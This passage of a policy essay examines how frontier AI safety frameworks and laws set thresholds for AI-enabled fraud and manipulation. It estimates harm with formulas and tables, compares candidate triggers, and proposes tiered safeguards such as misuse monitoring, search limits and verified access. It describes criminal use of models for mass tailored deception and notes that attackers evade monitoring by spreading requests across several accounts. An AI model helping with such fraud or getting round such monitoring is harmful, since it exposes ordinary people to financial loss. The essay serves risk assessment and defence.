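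Google DeepMind's relevant category is harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines its critical level as the ability to change beliefs and behavior substantially in "high stakes contexts", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording doesn't require one big incident, so many small losses could in principle add up to severe harm. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked" levels in some domains to catch less extreme risks earlier. A tracked level would suit fraud better than one designed for catastrophes.

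According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft rates a model as a medium cyber risk if it helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing or social engineering by automating parts of the planning. The high level concerns highly disruptive or destructive attacks. A model that ran a complete fraud against thousands of bookkeepers would exceed the medium description without clearly meeting the high one.

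### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with this law. The framework's definition of severe harm includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident".

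At the $136 average payoff that Heiding and colleagues used, a fraud would need more than seven million victims in a single incident to reach $1 billion. A regulator might treat everything that one criminal system does as a single incident, but the threshold would still be very high. The Chinese dating studio that used Claude reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and each would have had to lose $40,000 for the total to reach $1 billion.

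The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the template, manipulation includes distorting people's behavior through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", but only if the targets are large populations or important decision-makers.

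Automated fraud against millions of people could meet that description, but an attack on one roofing company could not. OpenAI's examples of manipulation all concern public opinion and politics, so a company can comply by studying propaganda without ever testing for fraud. The METR template leaves each developer to define the risk tiers, so the code doesn't appear to set a numerical threshold either.

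### Many small losses

Meta's exclusion of gradual harms and OpenAI's preference for monitoring both suggest that dispersed fraud should be left to fraud law, online platforms and banks. There is a good case for this. Solheim's bank sees the payment and can delay it, whereas the model's developer sees only a request for a polite letter about a roof. Fraud also happens every day, so banks and platforms can learn from their losses and adjust, which would be far too dangerous with engineered pandemics. Rules written for catastrophes also call for drastic measures, such as withholding a model. Doing that because a model writes good emails would deprive millions of honest users of a useful tool, while criminals would switch to another one.

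The opposing argument is that a threshold based on the size of each incident misses large total losses. If a million people lose $1,000 each, they lose $1 billion together, but no single loss exceeds $1,000. Better tailoring could keep adding incidents without ever crossing the threshold, because it doesn't necessarily make each one bigger. Banks and police deal with fraud only after a model has made it cheaper to commit, and victims lose whatever their banks don't refund. Learning from losses works only if somebody can reverse the decision that caused them, and a developer can't recall a downloadable model after releasing it.

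In its report, the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novices, as opposed to uplift that lets one person carry out an enormous attack.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating measurement and restriction as one decision. The case for leaving fraud to banks is a strong argument against halting a model's development over phishing, but a weak one against measuring how much the model helps attackers, since banks could use the result to prepare. A threshold for dispersed harm could be much lower than one for catastrophes and lead to much milder action. The two sides would still disagree about the size of the total harm, which is an empirical question.

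### Adding up a year's harm

A simple estimate of the added yearly harm is

$$H = \Delta N \times c \times q \times L$$

where $\Delta N$ is the number of extra attempts a year that attackers make because they have the model, $c$ is the click rate, $q$ is the conversion rate and $L$ is the average loss per victim. If $\Delta N$ counts messages sent, then $c$ must also be a share of messages sent.

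Suppose that models lead to 50 million extra attempts a year, that 10% of recipients click, that 2% of clicks end in a loss, and that the average loss is $1,000. There would then be 100,000 extra victims a year, with total losses of $100 million. These inputs are all invented. The next table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly harm, low to high |
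|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Click rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | $50 million to $200 million |
| Conversion rate | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | $25 million to $400 million |
| Average loss | $250 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $25 million to $400 million |

Doubling any input doubles the estimated harm, so the input we know least about, here the number of extra attempts, contributes most to the uncertainty in the estimate. If the inputs are independent and their ranges equally reliable, attempts account for about 55% of the variance in the result on a logarithmic scale, and the click rate for only 5%. The click rate has a narrow range because field experiments have mostly measured that input, so measuring it better would do little to improve the estimate.

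Because all four inputs are uncertain, the estimated harm ranges from about $300,000 a year, with all of them at their low values, to $32 billion a year, with all of them at their high values. In the high case, eight million people lose $4,000 each, and no single loss is close to $1 billion.

Treating the inputs as independent is also a simplification. If criminals can collect from only 20,000 more victims a year, the harm cannot exceed $20 million, however many messages they send. If criminals already pursue the richest victims, the average loss may fall as the number of attempts rises.

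The formula leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway and now work better. Suppose criminals already send 200 million generic messages a year with a click rate of 4%, and a model raises that rate to 10%. At the same conversion rate and average loss, this adds $240 million, more than twice the $100 million from the extra attempts. A full estimate has to subtract one total from the other:

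$$H = N_1 c_1 q_1 L_1 - N_0 c_0 q_0 L_0$$

The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. In the example, the result is $500 million minus $160 million, or $340 million.

Either figure measures the combined effect of all language models. If criminals can switch freely between ten equally good models, withholding one prevents almost none of the loss, even though withholding all ten would prevent all of it. Each of the ten developers, considering only its own model, could therefore truthfully say that the model's effect is negligible.

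### Choosing a trigger

Expected harm is too uncertain to be a trigger by itself, but it can help determine how strict a more measurable trigger should be. The evidence on tailored deception suggests four candidate triggers, which can give different results for the same system. The table applies them, with invented cutoffs, to the small models and the human expert in the experiment at the German university. It calculates costs at the world average wage and uses a conversion rate of 2.35%.

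| Trigger | Expert | Small models | Would it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at least equal to a skilled human's | 24 clicks per 100 emails | 10 clicks per 100 emails | No |
| Cost per success at most half a human's | $1.09 per click | $0.30 per click | Yes |
| Break-even victim value below $20 | $46 | $13 | Yes |
| Better than the best downloadable model | – | The models were downloadable themselves | No |

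A threshold set at a skilled human's performance is the easiest to explain, but it may trigger too late, because a cheap model that is half as persuasive as an expert can still do far more damage than the expert. Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on which human the study recruits. The threshold is still useful for attacks on valuable targets, where quality limits the attacker more than cost does.

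Cost per success combines quality with speed, so it catches the cheap, mediocre system that the first trigger misses. However, a price cut can set off this trigger even if the model hasn't changed. That seems right for a risk that depends on cost, but developers would have to repeat the assessment whenever they release a model or lower prices. A low cost per click also matters little if criminals can't get the money out, so the trigger should count submitted passwords or changed bank details where possible.

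The break-even victim value extends the same quantity to the payment, so it equals the average cost of obtaining one paying victim. It shows who becomes worth attacking. If it falls from $46 to $13, for example, a choir member with $40 in her account becomes a profitable target for a rational fraudster. But nobody can ethically measure how often targets pay, so the value depends on an assumed conversion rate. It also depends on an assumed wage, and at the US average wage the expert's break-even value would be about $715 instead of $46. A developer can reduce this problem by fixing both assumptions in advance and tracking how the value changes from one model to the next.

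Gain over the best downloadable model measures what a criminal would lose if the developer restricted its own product. On Wen and Li's identification task, that loss was almost nothing in 2026, because two downloadable models did about as well as the best commercial ones. That is a fair reason not to impose restrictions on one company that its competitors don't face. But the baseline rises as downloadable models improve. If six successive models each add five correct identifications per hundred targets, and the baseline catches up each time, none of them reaches a threshold set at a gain of ten, although attackers end up with 30 more correct identifications per hundred.

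For biological weapons, developers have already addressed this problem by freezing the baseline. One of OpenAI's tiers compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and a footnote in Anthropic's policy suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. With a frozen baseline, the second of the six models would have crossed the threshold. But eventually every new model exceeds a frozen baseline, which then no longer distinguishes one release from another. The baseline also becomes harder to reproduce as search engines build in AI.

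It makes sense to use both baselines. Comparing a model with the frozen one shows whether banks, employers and email providers need better defenses, and comparing it with the downloadable one shows whether restricting that model would help. Anthropic's policy also guards against relying too much on comparisons with other companies' models. If the company justifies going ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits. If that argument plays a major role, its board and an independent trust must also approve the decision.

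Whichever trigger a developer chooses, it needs a rule for unclear results. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Under that rule, the automated system in the experiment with 101 volunteers would count as equal to the human experts, because the groups were too small to rule out equality. The developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, which gives it a reason to run larger studies. To keep costs down, it could test for fraud the way Meta tests for hacking, starting with cheap tests and moving on to realistic ones only if the model does well. For fraud, the cheap test might be whether the model can compile correct profiles of consenting volunteers.

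### Matching the response to the level

The two baselines suggest a scale on which each level keeps the measures of the one before.

| Level | Evidence | Developer | Banks, employers and email providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception costs much less than it did before AI, but the model adds little to downloadable ones | Monitor for misuse and share the findings | Retire security questions and confirm new bank details by phone |
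| 2 | The model is clearly better than downloadable ones at finding and profiling people | Limit bulk person searches | Warn the people and staff most exposed |
| 3 | The model is clearly better across the whole sequence, from search to reply | Verify users who want agents that research and contact many people | Test defenses before the general release |

Monitoring suits fraud because single requests look innocent, but it is suspicious when an account profiles 400 bookkeepers a day and writes each of them a notice about new bank details. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring for suspicious patterns over time as one possible safeguard. It also warns that manual review is slow, that abuse is hard to tell from honest research without invading users' privacy, and that attackers can spread their requests over several accounts. To detect operations like the dating studio, which spread its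 work over several companies, developers would have to share what they find.

A daily limit on how many private individuals one account can research wouldn't stop a determined fraudster, but it would raise the cost. Suppose an account may research 20 people a day, costs a criminal $20 to set up, and lasts five days before the developer closes it. That adds 20 cents per target, which would raise the break-even value of an automated attack from $7 to about $23 in the profit model of Heiding and colleagues. Recruiters and journalists also research many people, so the limit would need exceptions. It should count searches rather than answers, because the agents that Wen and Li tested had often found a person before declining to name them.

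Verified access means users must prove who they are before using a risky capability. METR's template requires this for advanced hacking abilities. The Forum points out that people can forge credentials and that small organizations may fail strict checks. For fraud, verifying everyone who wants help with an email would be unreasonable, so the requirement should apply only to agents that look up large numbers of people and then write to them.

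None of these three measures works once a developer has released a model's weights, because users can run the model anywhere. Meta assesses open releases separately and assumes attackers may retrain the model. So for a downloadable model, evidence at the second level would already be a reason to hold back the weights. Each open release also raises the baseline against which other developers measure their own models.

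Retiring security questions, by contrast, works against every model, including those already on criminals' computers. Developers can't retire the questions themselves, but they can publish results that persuade others to. The case for retiring them doesn't depend on any threshold, because people could find many mothers' maiden names in public records long before chatbots existed. Solheim's email provider could switch to reset codes now, as long as it gives customers who have lost their phones another way to reset their passwords.
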